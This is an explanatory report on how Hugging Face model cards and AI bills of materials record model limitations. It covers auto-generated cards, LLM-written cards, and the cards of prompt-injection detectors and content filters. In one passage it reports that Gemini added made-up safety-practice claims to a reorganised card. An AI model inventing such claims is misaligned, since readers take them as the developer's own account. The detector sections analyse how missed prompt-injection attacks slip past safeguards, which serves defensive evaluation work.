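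The evidence for this has some problems. Cards from one developer would cluster even if their safety sections were very different, because they share product names and formatting. Cards that reproduce an acceptable use policy would also have high keyword counts, since such policies list subjects like violence, weapons and child abuse, so some of Meta's lead could come from its list of forbidden uses. Chae and colleagues also give no figure for the developer's influence to compare with the R² for downloads.

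Other studies support the same conclusion, though. Wu and colleagues trained software to tell popular models from unpopular ones by features such as card length, links and file layout, then tested it on kinds of models that were not in its training data. They measured its accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the software ranks a random popular model above a random unpopular one. The AUC fell by 0.149 on average when they switched to a different type of task, for example from language to images, and by 0.171 when they switched to a different type of uploader, for example from companies to universities. The difference between the two drops was larger when they defined popularity by likes (0.123 and 0.162). This suggests that the way people present a model depends somewhat more on who they are than on what the model does.

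Models developed by companies aren't reliably well documented. Meta, Google and Alibaba are all large companies, but their model cards differ widely. In Chakraborti and colleagues' leaderboard group, companies had about 80% lower odds of documenting risks than other uploaders with similar models, although few models in that group had any documented risks.

Developers' habits seem to matter more. Chakraborti and colleagues scanned the cards of their 456,545 ready-to-use models with a tool that Hugging Face's ethics team had built to detect filled-in sections. They found documented risks for 2.2% of the models and a reported evaluation for 15.9%, but only about 0.1% had an evaluation, risks and carbon emissions all documented. In the smaller group of 7,092 models, the odds of documenting risks were almost nine times as high if the developer had reported the carbon emissions from training. Carbon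 emissions don't indicate how a model fails, so the most likely explanation is that some developers fill in the whole template and others don't.

Models trained on medical, legal or financial data were not clearly more likely than other models to have their risks documented, even though their errors could do more damage.

The *AI Transparency Atlas* separately compares developers. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models grade the public documentation of 50 AI models, including some that are not available for download. The software searched technical reports and company blogs as well as model cards, and gave the most weight to safety. Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and xAI scored about 80%, while smaller providers scored between 40% and 65%. Mamirov and colleagues note that small developers may lack the staff that thorough documentation requires for testing safety and tracking data and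 versions.

Even with the large companies included, the 50 models together lost 148 of 200 possible points for information on deceptive behaviour, 124 of 200 for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 116 of 200 for child safety.

A few developers account for many of the most popular models, so one developer could improve many model cards at once. If Alibaba tested each Qwen model for failures and added a section on the results to its card template, it could improve almost a fifth of the 500 most-downloaded cards.

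## Machine-readable records for 97,940 models

A company that uses hundreds of models will often check them with software, which needs information in fixed fields. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is meant to provide this in a machine-readable inventory of a model's components, data, licence and documentation. Md Erfan, Ahmed Ryan and Md Rayhanur Rahman of the University of Alabama generated AIBOMs for 97,940 Hugging Face models and published the results in July 2026 as *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. Only about one record in six had anything in the field for technical limitations, but some of the gaps seem to come from the software that builds the records rather than from the model cards.

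### What an AI bill of materials is for

The AIBOM extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of a program's components. Most programs contain code from many outside developers. When someone finds a security flaw in that code, a company with SBOMs can search them to see which of its products are affected. AI models also have components, such as training datasets, software libraries and often an older model that the developer adapted. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from France's cybersecurity agency, lists faster responses to vulnerabilities and security breaches as a main benefit.

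An AIBOM can also record a model's limitations. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements for these records. The "model description" element covers a model's known weaknesses and limitations, its capabilities, and the models it descends from. Other elements cover security controls, such as defences against prompt injection, and links to databases of known vulnerabilities. These are closer to a threat model than anything in the two standard card templates, although users can't learn from a list of defences which attacks they stop.

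The guidance is voluntary. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group cautions that an AIBOM does little for security unless organisations connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

### How the OWASP generator builds a record

Erfan and colleagues used a free tool from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that maintains standards and tools for software security. The tool's developers presented it at a security conference in 2025 and later gave it to the foundation, according to OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025).

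A user enters the name of a Hugging Face model. The generator fetches the repository's metadata, model card and configuration files, picks out the information it recognises, and writes it into a file in CycloneDX, a standard format for bills of materials. It then counts the filled fields and calculates a completeness score out of 100. On the tool's web page, OWASP presents the score as a measure of how well a model is documented, but acknowledges that much of the information on Hugging Face is unstructured.

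Software can fill some fields by copying information from the repository, even if the uploader has written nothing. For example, OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, the manual for describing AI models in CycloneDX, shows a record for Alibaba's Qwen-7B. The model's name is the owner's name followed by the repository's name. Its version is the code that Hugging Face assigns to a particular state of the files, and its identifier combines the name and the version.

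Limitations are harder to capture because developers write them as free text. The instructions for OWASP's *AIBOM Generator* list two optional settings that might help. One uses an AI model to find more metadata, and the other summarises the model's description. Erfan and colleagues don't report whether they used either.

### What the records contained

Erfan and colleagues collected Hugging Face's entries for 2,942,466 public models. Generating an AIBOM for each would have taken too much computing and run into its limits on automated requests, so they kept only models with more than 100 downloads. That left 97,940 models (3.3% of the total), about 84% of them for text generation. The results therefore don't cover rarely downloaded models, which make up the vast majority of the total.

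| Field | Share of 97,940 records |
|---|---|
| Name, version and identifier | 100% |
| Description | 99.99% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description with meaningful content | 0.22% |
| Intended use | 0.00% |
| Ethical considerations | 0.00% |

Almost every record had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained anything beyond placeholder text.

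Erfan and colleagues checked only descriptions for meaningful text and left the same check of the limitations field to future work. "May produce errors" would therefore count as much as a list of tested failures, and so might the placeholder text that some training software writes into new cards. At best, the 16.74% is the share of cards with a filled-in limitations section, and the share with a substantive limitation is probably much lower. However, the generator may have missed some stated limits, in which case 16.74% understates the share of cards that mention any.

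### Valid records and informative ones

All 97,940 records were valid because the researchers discarded any that were not. They counted a record as valid if a program could open it and it had the main parts of a CycloneDX document, such as the format's name and version. This check doesn't cover whether the contents are correct or useful.

OWASP's own guide contains an example of the difference. It shows how to record Qwen-7B's score of 58.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with a confidence interval, the range in which the true score probably lies. The interval given is 94.28 to 95.72, which is far above the score. The explanation below the example describes it as "95% ±0.72", so whoever wrote it apparently mistook the 95% confidence level for the score. With about 14,000 questions, the correct interval would be roughly 57.4 to 59.0. A program that checks only whether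 the right fields are present would accept either interval.

A record with little content can still help trace a model. If researchers find malicious code in a model file, a company can search its AIBOMs for that model's name and version, which are in every record. The records are less reliable for tracing a bad dataset, since only 39.35% list any datasets. Most of the records don't help someone decide whether a model is safe for a particular purpose.

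### How a nearly empty record scores 46.6

The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100, but because of the formula used to calculate it, this does not mean that the typical model was about half documented.

The generator sorts the fields into five categories. Within each category, it divides the number of filled fields by the total number of fields and multiplies the result by the category's weight. It adds up the five results and then applies penalties:

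- 10% off if two or three "critical" fields are missing
- 20% off if four or more critical fields are missing
- 5% off if five or more "important" fields are missing, in addition to any penalty for critical fields

The next table applies the formula to the average share of fields filled in each category, and then to the lowest share that Erfan and colleagues observed.

| Category | Weight | Average share filled | Points at the average | Points at the lowest share |
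|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.00 | 8.0 |
| Basic component information | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 | 14.3 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 | 1.8 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 | 5.0 |
| Subtotal | 100 | | 57.00 | 49.1 |
| After a 5% penalty | | | 54.2 | 46.6 |

The calculated average is about 54.2, close to the reported 54.31. The difference is about what one would expect if one record in twenty had not received the penalty. The lowest possible combination gives 46.6, exactly the lowest score in the study. Almost all models therefore seem to have received the 5% penalty, and the larger penalties for critical fields seem to have applied rarely or never.

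A model with a score of 46.6 has almost no documentation. Its record gets 20 points for fields that describe the record itself, such as its format and serial number, 8 points for naming a primary purpose and a supplier, and 5 points for links to the model's page and download location. Another 14.3 points come from the model's name, type, version, identifier and description. The description earns its points even when it is only a placeholder. Only 1.8 of the 49.1 points before the penalty come from the model-card category. The software can fill in nearly everything else without the developer's help.

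In practice, the scale starts at 46.6 and ends at 68.7, well below 100, with 269 models sharing the top score. The average score was less than 8 points above the bottom of that range. A company that set a pass mark of 50 would accept at least three quarters of the models, even though fewer than 17% had any text about technical limitations.

The weights also give developers little reason to describe limitations. Before penalties, a link to a research paper is worth 2.5 points, because the external references category has four fields for 10 points, and stating a licence is worth about 2.9. A limitations entry is worth at most 1.8 points. The paper doesn't give the number of fields in the model-card category, so the exact value is unknown, but the lowest score in that category was 1.8, and a record needs at least one filled field to score anything.

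Many of the 269 top-scoring models were quantized (compressed) versions of well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Someone who compresses a model can copy the original card, including the limitations it lists, and the copy will score just as well. The score doesn't reflect whether anyone tested the compressed version.

### Why some fields are always empty

Seven of the model-card fields were empty in every record. They include intended use, ethical considerations, training information, and evaluation metrics. Erfan and colleagues call these major documentation gaps and recommend that developers write more complete cards.

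Yet earlier studies found such text in the cards themselves. About a fifth of the cards in Lang Oreamuno and colleagues' sample had text under an intended-use heading, and about three quarters of those in Liang and colleagues' count had a training section. If even 1% of Erfan and colleagues' models had text on intended use, a generator that could detect it would have filled the field in about 980 records. The actual count was zero, which suggests that the generator never fills the field.

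The evaluation metrics field was empty in all 97,940 records, even though Erfan and colleagues had collected evaluation metrics from the hub when they assembled their list of models. Test results have their own field in the card's header, so a program can find them without interpreting prose.

The CycloneDX format isn't the obstacle either, since OWASP's guide describes fields for a model's intended users, use cases, technical limitations, performance trade-offs and ethical considerations. Its questions about technical limitations are good ones, covering the kinds of data on which the model will probably do badly and the factors that might worsen its performance. A developer who answered both would have documented a substantive limitation.

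The most likely explanation is that the generator, at least with the settings the researchers used, cannot copy this information from a card into the record. If so, a developer who added an excellent section on intended use would still get an empty field. The same problem probably affects the descriptions. Only 211 of the 97,940 records had a meaningful one, but nearly all popular models have a card, and most of those cards are unlikely to lack a description.

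Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the way the generator extracts information may influence which fields appear. They checked 100 records by hand, but against the generator's own score reports, not the model cards. This check shows that the scores were copied correctly, but not how much information the generator missed. Measuring that would require comparing a few hundred cards with their records. An earlier generator called ALOHA had similar problems on 312 models because the metadata was incomplete and the cards had no standard structure.

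The zeros are therefore weak evidence about what developers write. The 16.74% figure for technical limitations is better evidence because the generator can fill that field, but it still depends on the tool as well as the cards.

### Which models had limitations in their records

Technical limitations appeared far more often for models whose developers had supplied other information. If the generator's weaknesses were the only explanation, the results would probably be similar for all kinds of models.

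| Link to a paper | Declared dataset | Models | Technical limitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 8,589 | 49.04% |
| No | Yes | 29,953 | 24.4% |
| Yes | No | 4,639 | 20.5% |
| No | No | 54,769 | 7.16% |

A developer who has written a paper has usually tested the model and had to discuss its weaknesses for reviewers, so they already have material for a limitations section. Some developers may also document everything more carefully, as Chakraborti and colleagues' result on carbon emissions suggested. The contrast therefore doesn't show that adding a paper or a dataset would lead a developer to write about limitations.

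Erfan and colleagues write that the pattern holds consistently across tasks, but image classification is an exception. Among the 740 image classifiers with both a paper and a dataset, only 13.78% had records that listed technical limitations, compared with 43.10% of those with a dataset but no paper and 25.53% of those with neither. A large family of models sharing one card template, with a citation and a dataset but no limitations section, could explain this result.

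Another odd result affects the headline figure of 49.04%. Technical limitations appeared in the records of 37.02% of models with a paper, a dataset and a licence, compared with 83.62% of the 2,216 models that had a paper and a dataset but no licence. The study doesn't explain why models without a licence were so much more likely to have limitations recorded.

A shared model card seems a more likely explanation than unusually careful developers. If a few uploaders published hundreds of models with the same card, which had a limitations section but no licence, each copy would count as a separate model. Careful developers would probably have covered safety risks too, but only 6.68% of these unlicensed models had a safety-risk assessment, compared with 28.57% of the licensed ones. About three quarters of the 2,216 are text-generation models, which is consistent with a shared card but doesn't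 prove it.

Among licensed models, the share with technical limitations is 37.02% for those with both a paper and a dataset, and 9.37% for those with neither. This is a fourfold difference, compared with almost sevenfold when unlicensed models are included.

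## Model cards written by software

Software writes many model cards, wholly or in part. Sometimes a program fills in a fixed template after training a model, and sometimes a language model writes the card from files and papers about the model. The card can only contain information that the software has. A training program records its own settings and scores, and a language model can add whatever the developers wrote down elsewhere, but neither has information about failures that nobody has looked for.

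### The card that a training library writes

Transformers is Hugging Face's free software library for loading and training models. Developers often use it to fine-tune existing models, which means training them further on new data. They can upload the finished model to the hub with one command. According to Hugging Face's *model sharing* guide, this command automatically adds the results and the hyperparameters (the settings of a training run, such as how many examples the program processes at a time) to the model card.

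The library's source code shows where each part of the card comes from. In version 4.35.0, Hugging Face used these sources:

| Part of the card | Source of the text |
|---|---|
| Title | The name of the folder where the program saved the model |
| Licence | The original model's licence, unless the developer enters another |
| Original model | The name under which the program loaded it |
| Dataset | The name stored with the data, if there is one |
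| Test scores | The log of the training run |
| Model description | Always "More information needed" |
| Intended uses & limitations | Always "More information needed" |
| Training and evaluation data | Always "More information needed" |
| Hyperparameters | The settings of the training run |
| Software versions | The software installed on the computer |

A developer can give the program a language, licence or dataset name to put on the card, but the program has no input for limitations. The developer can add those only by editing the card afterwards.

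The library also adds a comment to the file, saying it wrote the card "according to the information the Trainer had access to" (the Trainer is the part of the library that runs the training). The comment includes advice to proofread and complete the card, then delete the comment. Visitors to the model's page don't see this advice, because the hub hides comments when it displays a card.

The card of a model called *transformers* still contains the comment and all three placeholders. Its automatic entries can also be misleading. The card describes the model as "trained from scratch on the generator dataset", and both parts of that description are probably wrong. The model is tagged "sft", short for supervised fine-tuning, and the training run used about 18,000 examples (2,990 steps of six examples each), far too few to train a useful language model from scratch.

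The source code suggests that the program wrote "trained from scratch" because it had no public name for the original model, for instance because the developer had loaded that model from a folder on their own computer. "Generator" is probably the name of the method that loaded the data. A reader who wanted to check the original model's limitations wouldn't know which model to look up, or even that there was one.

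### A detector that never raises an alarm

The name of sahilchat's *m1_promptguard_deberta* suggests that it detects prompt injection, but its card has no description to confirm this. Version 5.2.0 of the Transformers library wrote the card, with the same three placeholders as before. The card describes the model as a fine-tuned version of Microsoft's DeBERTa language model "on the None dataset". In the programming language Python, "None" means a missing value, so the library had no name for the data.

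The card does report test scores. Recall is the share of real attacks that a detector catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags. Both are 0 for this model, so it didn't flag a single text in the test. Its accuracy of 0.5 must therefore come entirely from harmless texts, which means that they made up half of the test set. The card doesn't give the size of the test set, but the scores would work out as follows for 1,000 texts:

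| Score | Value on the card | Result for 500 attacks and 500 harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0 | It catches none of the attacks |
| False positive rate | 0 | It flags none of the harmless texts |
| Accuracy | 0.5 | It is right about the 500 harmless texts |
| Precision | 0 | There are no alarms to assess |
| F1 | 0 | It catches no attacks, so the combined score is 0 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. It is undefined when there are no alarms, but the software enters 0, which would normally mean that every alarm was false.

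The likely cause is a failure during training. The card lists the model's loss, a measure of its errors, as "nan" ("not a number"). The loss and all other scores are the same after each of the three passes through the training data, so the calculation probably failed during the first pass.

An experienced developer would immediately see that the model is useless, but a less experienced one could use it to screen messages to a chatbot, notice that it never blocked a harmless message, and conclude that it was working well. The card doesn't warn against this, and the model's page supplies code for loading it. The model had only two downloads in the previous month, so it has probably done little harm.

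In this case the software had enough information to add a warning. A simple rule could insert the sentence "This model did not flag any of the test inputs" whenever recall and the false positive rate are both 0.

The scores on a working detector's card can also leave out important information. poteminr's *jailbreak_detector_v2* had 405 downloads in a month. Its card gives an accuracy of 0.8642 and an F1 score of 0.8523, but has only a placeholder under intended uses and limitations. Assuming that the F1 score refers to attacks, as is usual, these figures fit both a detector that catches 94% of attacks but wrongly flags 19% of harmless texts, and one that never raises a false alarm but misses 26% of attacks. A company using the first would need a way for customers to appeal against blocked messages, while a company using the second would need another check for attacks.

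A card can also leave unclear which version of a model its scores describe. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Autogenerated model cards not showing the best metrics when using "load_best_model_at_end=True"*, a user reported that a model had performed best after the seventh pass through the data, but its card gave the scores from the tenth. The user couldn't tell which version the library had uploaded. On poteminr's card, the main scores match the first of two passes, even though accuracy and F1 were higher after the second.

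### How common these cards are

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg collected data on the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. They found 1,247,149 model cards, so 67% of the models had one. The median card had about 238 words, and the shortest had 11 characters.

Laufer and colleagues also compared the cards of original models with those of models that other developers derived from them. On average, the original model's card was about twice as long as the derived model's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derived models had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These phrases appeared on the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour), but not on those of merged or compressed models. Laufer and colleagues conclude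 that the text probably comes from fine-tuning software. The hidden comment in Transformers cards contains one of the two phrases.

The 30% figure is only a rough estimate of the share of unfinished cards. It leaves out cards whose developers deleted the comment but kept the placeholders, and it includes cards whose developers completed every section but forgot to delete the comment.

The difference in length probably overstates how much documentation deteriorates from a model to its derivatives. A famous model with thousands of derivatives counts thousands of times in the comparison, and famous models tend to have long cards. A short card also matters less if it links to the original. But fine-tuning changes how a model behaves, so the original card may not describe the new model's failures.

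Nearly all derived models had some kind of card, while many models with no known relatives had none. This doesn't necessarily mean that the developers of derived models were more diligent, because developers record the original model in the card's header, so a model without a card usually can't be identified as a derivative.

Software can make a section more common if it measures what the section covers. In the 2022 data, Liang and colleagues found that automatic tools had apparently written 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact (84.8%). The tools, AutoNLP and its successor AutoTrain, train a model for the user and add its carbon emissions to the card. The text in these sections matched the tools' templates exactly. People may have written the other 97 sections, which appear in 0.3% of all cards.

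Of the seven model card sections that Liang and colleagues tracked over time, only environmental impact and training became more common, and training tools fill in both. The researchers' examples of typical training sections include sentences from the Transformers template, such as "The following hyperparameters were used during training". The large gap between training and limitations sections in the 2022 count therefore exists partly because software fills in training sections, while people write limitations sections.

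Evaluation sections became slightly rarer, even though the library also reports test scores. This may be because it lists them directly below the card's title, without an "Evaluation" heading.

### Early cards from language models

A language model can use much more information than a training program because it can read papers and code. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024) built an early system of this kind, CardGen, in *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*. Among the 10,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in October 2023, they found 4,829 cards that linked to a paper or to code on GitHub.

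CardGen answers 31 questions based on Hugging Face's template. For each question, a language model picks the sections of the paper and the GitHub README that seem most relevant and drafts an answer. The system uses this draft to search those sections for similar passages, and the language model then writes the final answer from those passages.

The researchers also gave the language model a role for each question. It answered the question on bias, risks and limitations as a "practical ethicist", which resembles Hugging Face's suggestion to involve someone who understands a model's effects on society. A role may change which issues the answer covers, but it doesn't add new facts about the model.

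Human raters compared eight cards for each of 50 models, one written by people and seven by different language models. The average scores for each quality add up to 36, the sum of the numbers from 1 to 8, so they appear to be average ranks, with 8 as the best. For completeness, the best language model, Claude 3 Opus, scored 7.28 and the human-written cards scored 1.92. For accuracy, the human-written cards were slightly ahead, with 6.66 to 6.56. The software wrote far more but was not more accurate. Ranks don't show how accurate any of the cards were in absolute terms.

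The software had more difficulty with limitations than with test results. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to score, from 0 to 100, how well the passages supported each answer.

| Language model | Bias, risks and limitations | Summary of test results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 71 | 85 |
| GPT-4 | 64 | 86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55 | 83 |
| Llama 2 70B | 32 | 64 |

This seems to be partly because the search found less useful text about limitations. For Claude 3 Opus, the passages scored 21 out of 100 for usefulness on the limitations question and 43 on the results question. When the sources contain little about a subject, a language model may fill the gap with plausible-sounding statements.

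These language models are several generations old, and current ones probably add fewer unsupported statements. But even a better language model can't identify a weakness that the paper left out. Liu and colleagues also warn that papers may overstate how good a model is, and a generated card could repeat the exaggeration.

### A test on 48 well-documented models

Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, tested a newer language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave it the files from 48 Hugging Face repositories, without the existing cards, and added a research paper for each of the 26 models that had one. Gemini had to cite a source for every piece of information and write "Insufficient information" where the files didn't contain enough for a section. The researchers left out the files with the models' trained parameters, so Gemini couldn't run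 any of the models to see how they behaved.

Toma and colleagues used the developers' own cards for comparison. They first had an older version of Gemini sort the text of these cards into the same template, with instructions not to add anything. It still added unsupported text to the ethical considerations section in 15 of the 48 cards. In ten of those it copied the template's own description of the section, and in the card for DeepSeek-V2-Chat it made up general claims about safety practices. The researchers removed these additions before the comparison. A reader could have mistaken the invented safety practices for the developer's own if the researchers had not checked.

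The next table shows how many cards had nothing in certain sections. The last column covers a second run, in which the researchers withheld the papers for the 26 models that had one.

| Section | Empty in developers' cards (of 48) | Empty in generated cards (of 48) | Empty without the paper (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveats | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Recommendations | 3 | 11 | 20 |
| Ethical considerations | 13 | 15 | 18 |
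| Out-of-scope uses | 19 | 16 | 19 |
| Results for separate groups or conditions | 14 | 20 | 23 |
| Decision thresholds | 45 | 33 | 24 |
| Preparation of training data | 20 | 7 | 4 |

Gemini did best when the repository contained the information it needed. Twenty of the 48 cards written by developers didn't describe how the training data was prepared, but Gemini could often work out part of this from the tokenizer file, which specifies how to split text into pieces for the model. Without that file, the section on data preparation was empty in 12 of 34 cards.

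The software did worse on caveats and recommendations. All but three of the developers had written something in each of these sections, probably drawing in part on experience they hadn't recorded in any other file. Writing "Insufficient information" was still better than inventing a warning, because it at least shows the reader that something is missing.

The exact numbers depend partly on chance. With the configuration files removed, 8 of 46 cards had an empty caveats section, compared with 12 of 48 when Gemini had all the files. Removing information can't have given Gemini new caveats, so the difference must come from variation between runs or from a greater tendency to guess.

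The test was also too hard in one respect, because some information existed only in the card that the researchers had removed. The licence section, for example, was empty in 14 of the developers' cards and 25 of the generated ones. In normal use, the software could also read the old card.

### What the similarity and accuracy scores leave out

Toma and colleagues measured how similar the generated cards were to the developers' cards by comparing numbers that represent the meaning of each text. A score near 1 means two texts have almost the same meaning. Whole cards scored 0.9 on average, which the researchers describe as high.

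Four sections had the highest average scores, between 0.88 and 0.91. They included decision thresholds and results for combinations of groups, such as older women. Yet 45 of the developers' cards and 33 of the generated cards had no decision thresholds, and 44 of the developers' cards and 41 of the generated cards had no results for combinations of groups. Two empty sections get a high score because "Not available" in one card and "Insufficient information" in the other mean much the same thing. The scores were lowest, between 0.76 and 0.80, for caveats, recommendations and the reasons for choosing the datasets.

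The overall score of 0.9 isn't very informative either, because a card can lose much of its advice to users and still score above 0.9. When the researchers withheld the papers and generated the cards again, the new cards had a median similarity of 0.91 to the first generated versions. But 20 of the 26 new cards had no recommendations, compared with at most 11 before.

Toma and colleagues used other language models as a jury to check whether the generated cards were correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared each section with the files it cited, and GPT-5 decided when they disagreed. The jury found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards (54.17%). The other 22 each had one to three incorrect sections.

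Most errors (60%) were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size. About 23% were claims that the sources didn't support. Sometimes the sources contradicted each other. The card for the speech recognition model Whisper large-v3 copied a technical setting from a paper about earlier versions, but the configuration file had a different value. A limitation copied from an old paper could be out of date in the same way.

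The 54.17% figure is less reliable than it looks, because Gemini was judging cards it had written itself and the researchers didn't verify the jury's verdicts. They did verify a similar jury's verdicts on whether text in the reorganised cards was misplaced, and they rejected 10 of its 38 objections.

The percentage also covers only what the cards contain. An entry of "Insufficient information" is presumably correct when the information is lacking, so a card could be free of errors without listing any limitations.

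The choice of models makes the method look better than it would on a typical repository. Toma and colleagues began with 944,178 models and kept the 1,000 most popular. From these they selected original models with English cards of at least 1,000 words, limited to one per organisation. More than half of the final 48 had a paper, whereas only 13.5% of the AI bills of materials for 97,940 models linked to one. Some of the original cards may also have been in Gemini's training data, since they belonged to popular public models.

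The repository of a typical fine-tuned model from an individual developer may contain little more than the parameters, a configuration file, a tokenizer file and the card that Transformers wrote. If someone removed the card from the prompt-injection detector's repository, as Toma and colleagues did in their test, even the record of its recall of 0 might disappear.

### Which gaps need new tests

Whether better software could fill a gap depends on whether the missing information already exists.

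| Missing information | Where it exists | How it could get onto the card |
|---|---|---|
| The detector flagged nothing in its test | Training log | A simple rule in the training library |
| The model ignores text beyond a certain length | Configuration file or code | A language model that reads the files |
| Weaknesses that the developers have published | Research paper | A language model that reads the paper |
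| Failures that a developer noticed but didn't record | The developer's memory | Questions to the developer |
| Failures on kinds of input that nobody has tried | Nowhere | New tests |
| Which attackers and attacks the detector is meant to stop | The developer's plans, if anywhere | A decision by the developer |

Better language models would help most with information that developers have already published. They would make fewer copying errors, detect conflicts between a paper and a configuration file, and explain what a recall of 0 means.

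Finding new failure cases requires testing the model. The training settings of the toxicity model in Mitchell and colleagues' sample card would not have revealed its errors on comments containing words such as "gay". Kadasi and colleagues had to run sentiment models to discover that the models performed poorly on Reddit comments.

An AI agent, a system that can write and run programs by itself, could run such tests in place of a person. It could download the failed prompt-injection detector, run it on a few hundred known attacks and harmless messages, and find within minutes that it flags none of them. For poteminr's detector, it could count missed attacks and false alarms separately, then repeat the test in other languages and with longer texts. These tests would reveal substantive limitations that reading alone could not.

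An agent would probably start by testing a detector on public collections of attacks. If the developer trained the detector on the same collections, it would do better in the test than against new attacks. The agent can't rule this out without knowing the training data, which both detectors' cards list only as "None". The agent also needs reliable answers to compare with the model's output. These are easy to get for known attacks but hard to get for sentiment, where the human labellers in Kadasi and colleagues' test often disagreed.

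Testing can establish only part of a detector's threat model. An agent can measure which attacks the detector stops, but not which ones the developer intended it to stop. It also cannot tell from the repository whether future users will have the detector screen typed messages, retrieved web pages or both. It could list the types of attack it tried and the share that got through, so that users can compare that list with the attacks they expect.

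Testing would also be expensive, since the hub has nearly three million models and large ones cost a lot to run. It could start with the most popular models, because fewer than 3,000 accounted for about half of all downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data. A detector with two downloads a month would be near the end of the queue, although a simple rule in the training library could have flagged its failure at almost no cost.

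## Cards of prompt-injection detectors and content filters

A missing limitation can do more harm on a safety tool's card than on most other cards, because people may rely on the tool instead of another defence. For example, a company might use an AI assistant to read incoming email and write replies, with an employee approving each reply in case an email contains hidden instructions. The company then finds a prompt-injection detector whose card reports a recall of 99%, and drops the approval step. If the employee used to stop 90 of every 100 attacks, a detector that catches 99 is an improvement. But if the detector catches only 37 of every 100 attacks this company receives, 63 get through instead of 10.

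A company may not notice for a long time that its detector is missing attacks, because a missed attack looks like an ordinary email, whereas anyone who reads a bad translation can see that it's wrong. False alarms are easier to see, but they also weaken protection, since staff who keep finding harmless messages in the queue of flagged emails may stop checking it or switch the detector off.

### Eight cards and one checklist

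Detectors look for attacks on an AI system, while content filters look for harmful material such as violent images or instructions for crimes. The tables below compare four cards for each kind of tool. The eight cards were hand-picked, so they can't show how common any gap is among safety tools in general.

Two of the detectors come from the security company Protect AI. Its *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection* (2023) covers version 1, and its *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* (2024) covers version 2. The third is Prompt Guard 2, whose two sizes share a card, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*. The fourth is a research model, leolee99's *PIGuard*.

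Of the four content filters, Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* screens text and images, and IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.1 8B* (which now has a newer version) screens text. Google's *ShieldGemma 2* and Falconsai's *Fine-Tuned Vision Transformer (ViT) for NSFW Image Classification* screen only images. NSFW stands for "not safe for work" and here refers to sexually explicit pictures.

Three of the checklist's eight items need explanation. Most of these models give each input a score, and software raises an alarm when the score exceeds a **decision threshold**. A lower threshold catches more attacks but flags more harmless texts, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. **Overlap** means that some test items also occur in the training data, which inflates test results because the model may have memorised those items. **Unfamiliar data** comes from sources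 that the developer didn't use in training, and results on it better predict how the model will perform in a real product.

| Detectors | Protect AI version 1 | Protect AI version 2 | Prompt Guard 2 | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Names prompt injection only | Names prompt injection, excludes jailbreaks | Explicit attempts to override instructions, by users or third parties | Names prompt injection only |
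| Languages | English | English | Eight tested | Not stated |
| Input length | 512 tokens, in sample code only | 512 tokens, in sample code only | 512 tokens, with advice on longer texts | Not stated |
| Decision threshold | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| False positives | Precision only | Precision, and a warning about system prompts | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Discussed for other detectors |
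| Failure cases | None | System prompts | Other languages, for the smaller model | Harmless text with alarming words, for other detectors |
| Tests on unfamiliar data | None | 20,000 prompts | Private test set | Only an improvement over the best rival |
| Overlap of training and test data | Not stated | Different datasets | Different datasets | Not stated |

| Content filters | Llama Guard 4 | ShieldGemma 2 | Granite Guardian 3.1 | Falconsai |
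|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | 14 kinds of harm; refers users to Prompt Guard 2 for attacks | Three kinds of harmful image; no attackers | Several kinds of harm, including jailbreaks | None |
| Languages | English and seven others | English, for synthetic training images | English | Not applicable |
| Input size | Tested mostly with three images | Not stated | Not stated | 224 by 224 pixels |
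| Decision threshold | None needed | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| False positives | 11% in English | Readers can calculate them | Combined scores only | Accuracy only |
| Failure cases | Predicted ones, such as defamation | Predicted ones, such as ambiguous wording | None | None |
| Tests on unfamiliar data | In-house test set of unstated origin | Synthetic in-house images | Public test sets | None |
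| Overlap of training and test data | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

None of the cards gives a threshold that would reproduce its scores. Llama Guard 4 doesn't need one because it writes "safe" or "unsafe", but the other seven models do. The omission is easy to miss on the Prompt Guard 2 card, where Meta reports how many attacks the model catches when 1% of harmless texts trigger an alarm. The sample code on the card picks the more likely label, which amounts to a threshold of 50%, so a developer who copies it can't tell whether their false positive rate will be close to 1%.

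IBM published some guidance on scores in *What is Granite Guardian?* rather than on the model card. It treats a score of up to 0.3 as low risk, 0.4 to 0.7 as medium and 0.8 or more as high, which leaves scores such as 0.35 and 0.75 outside any band.

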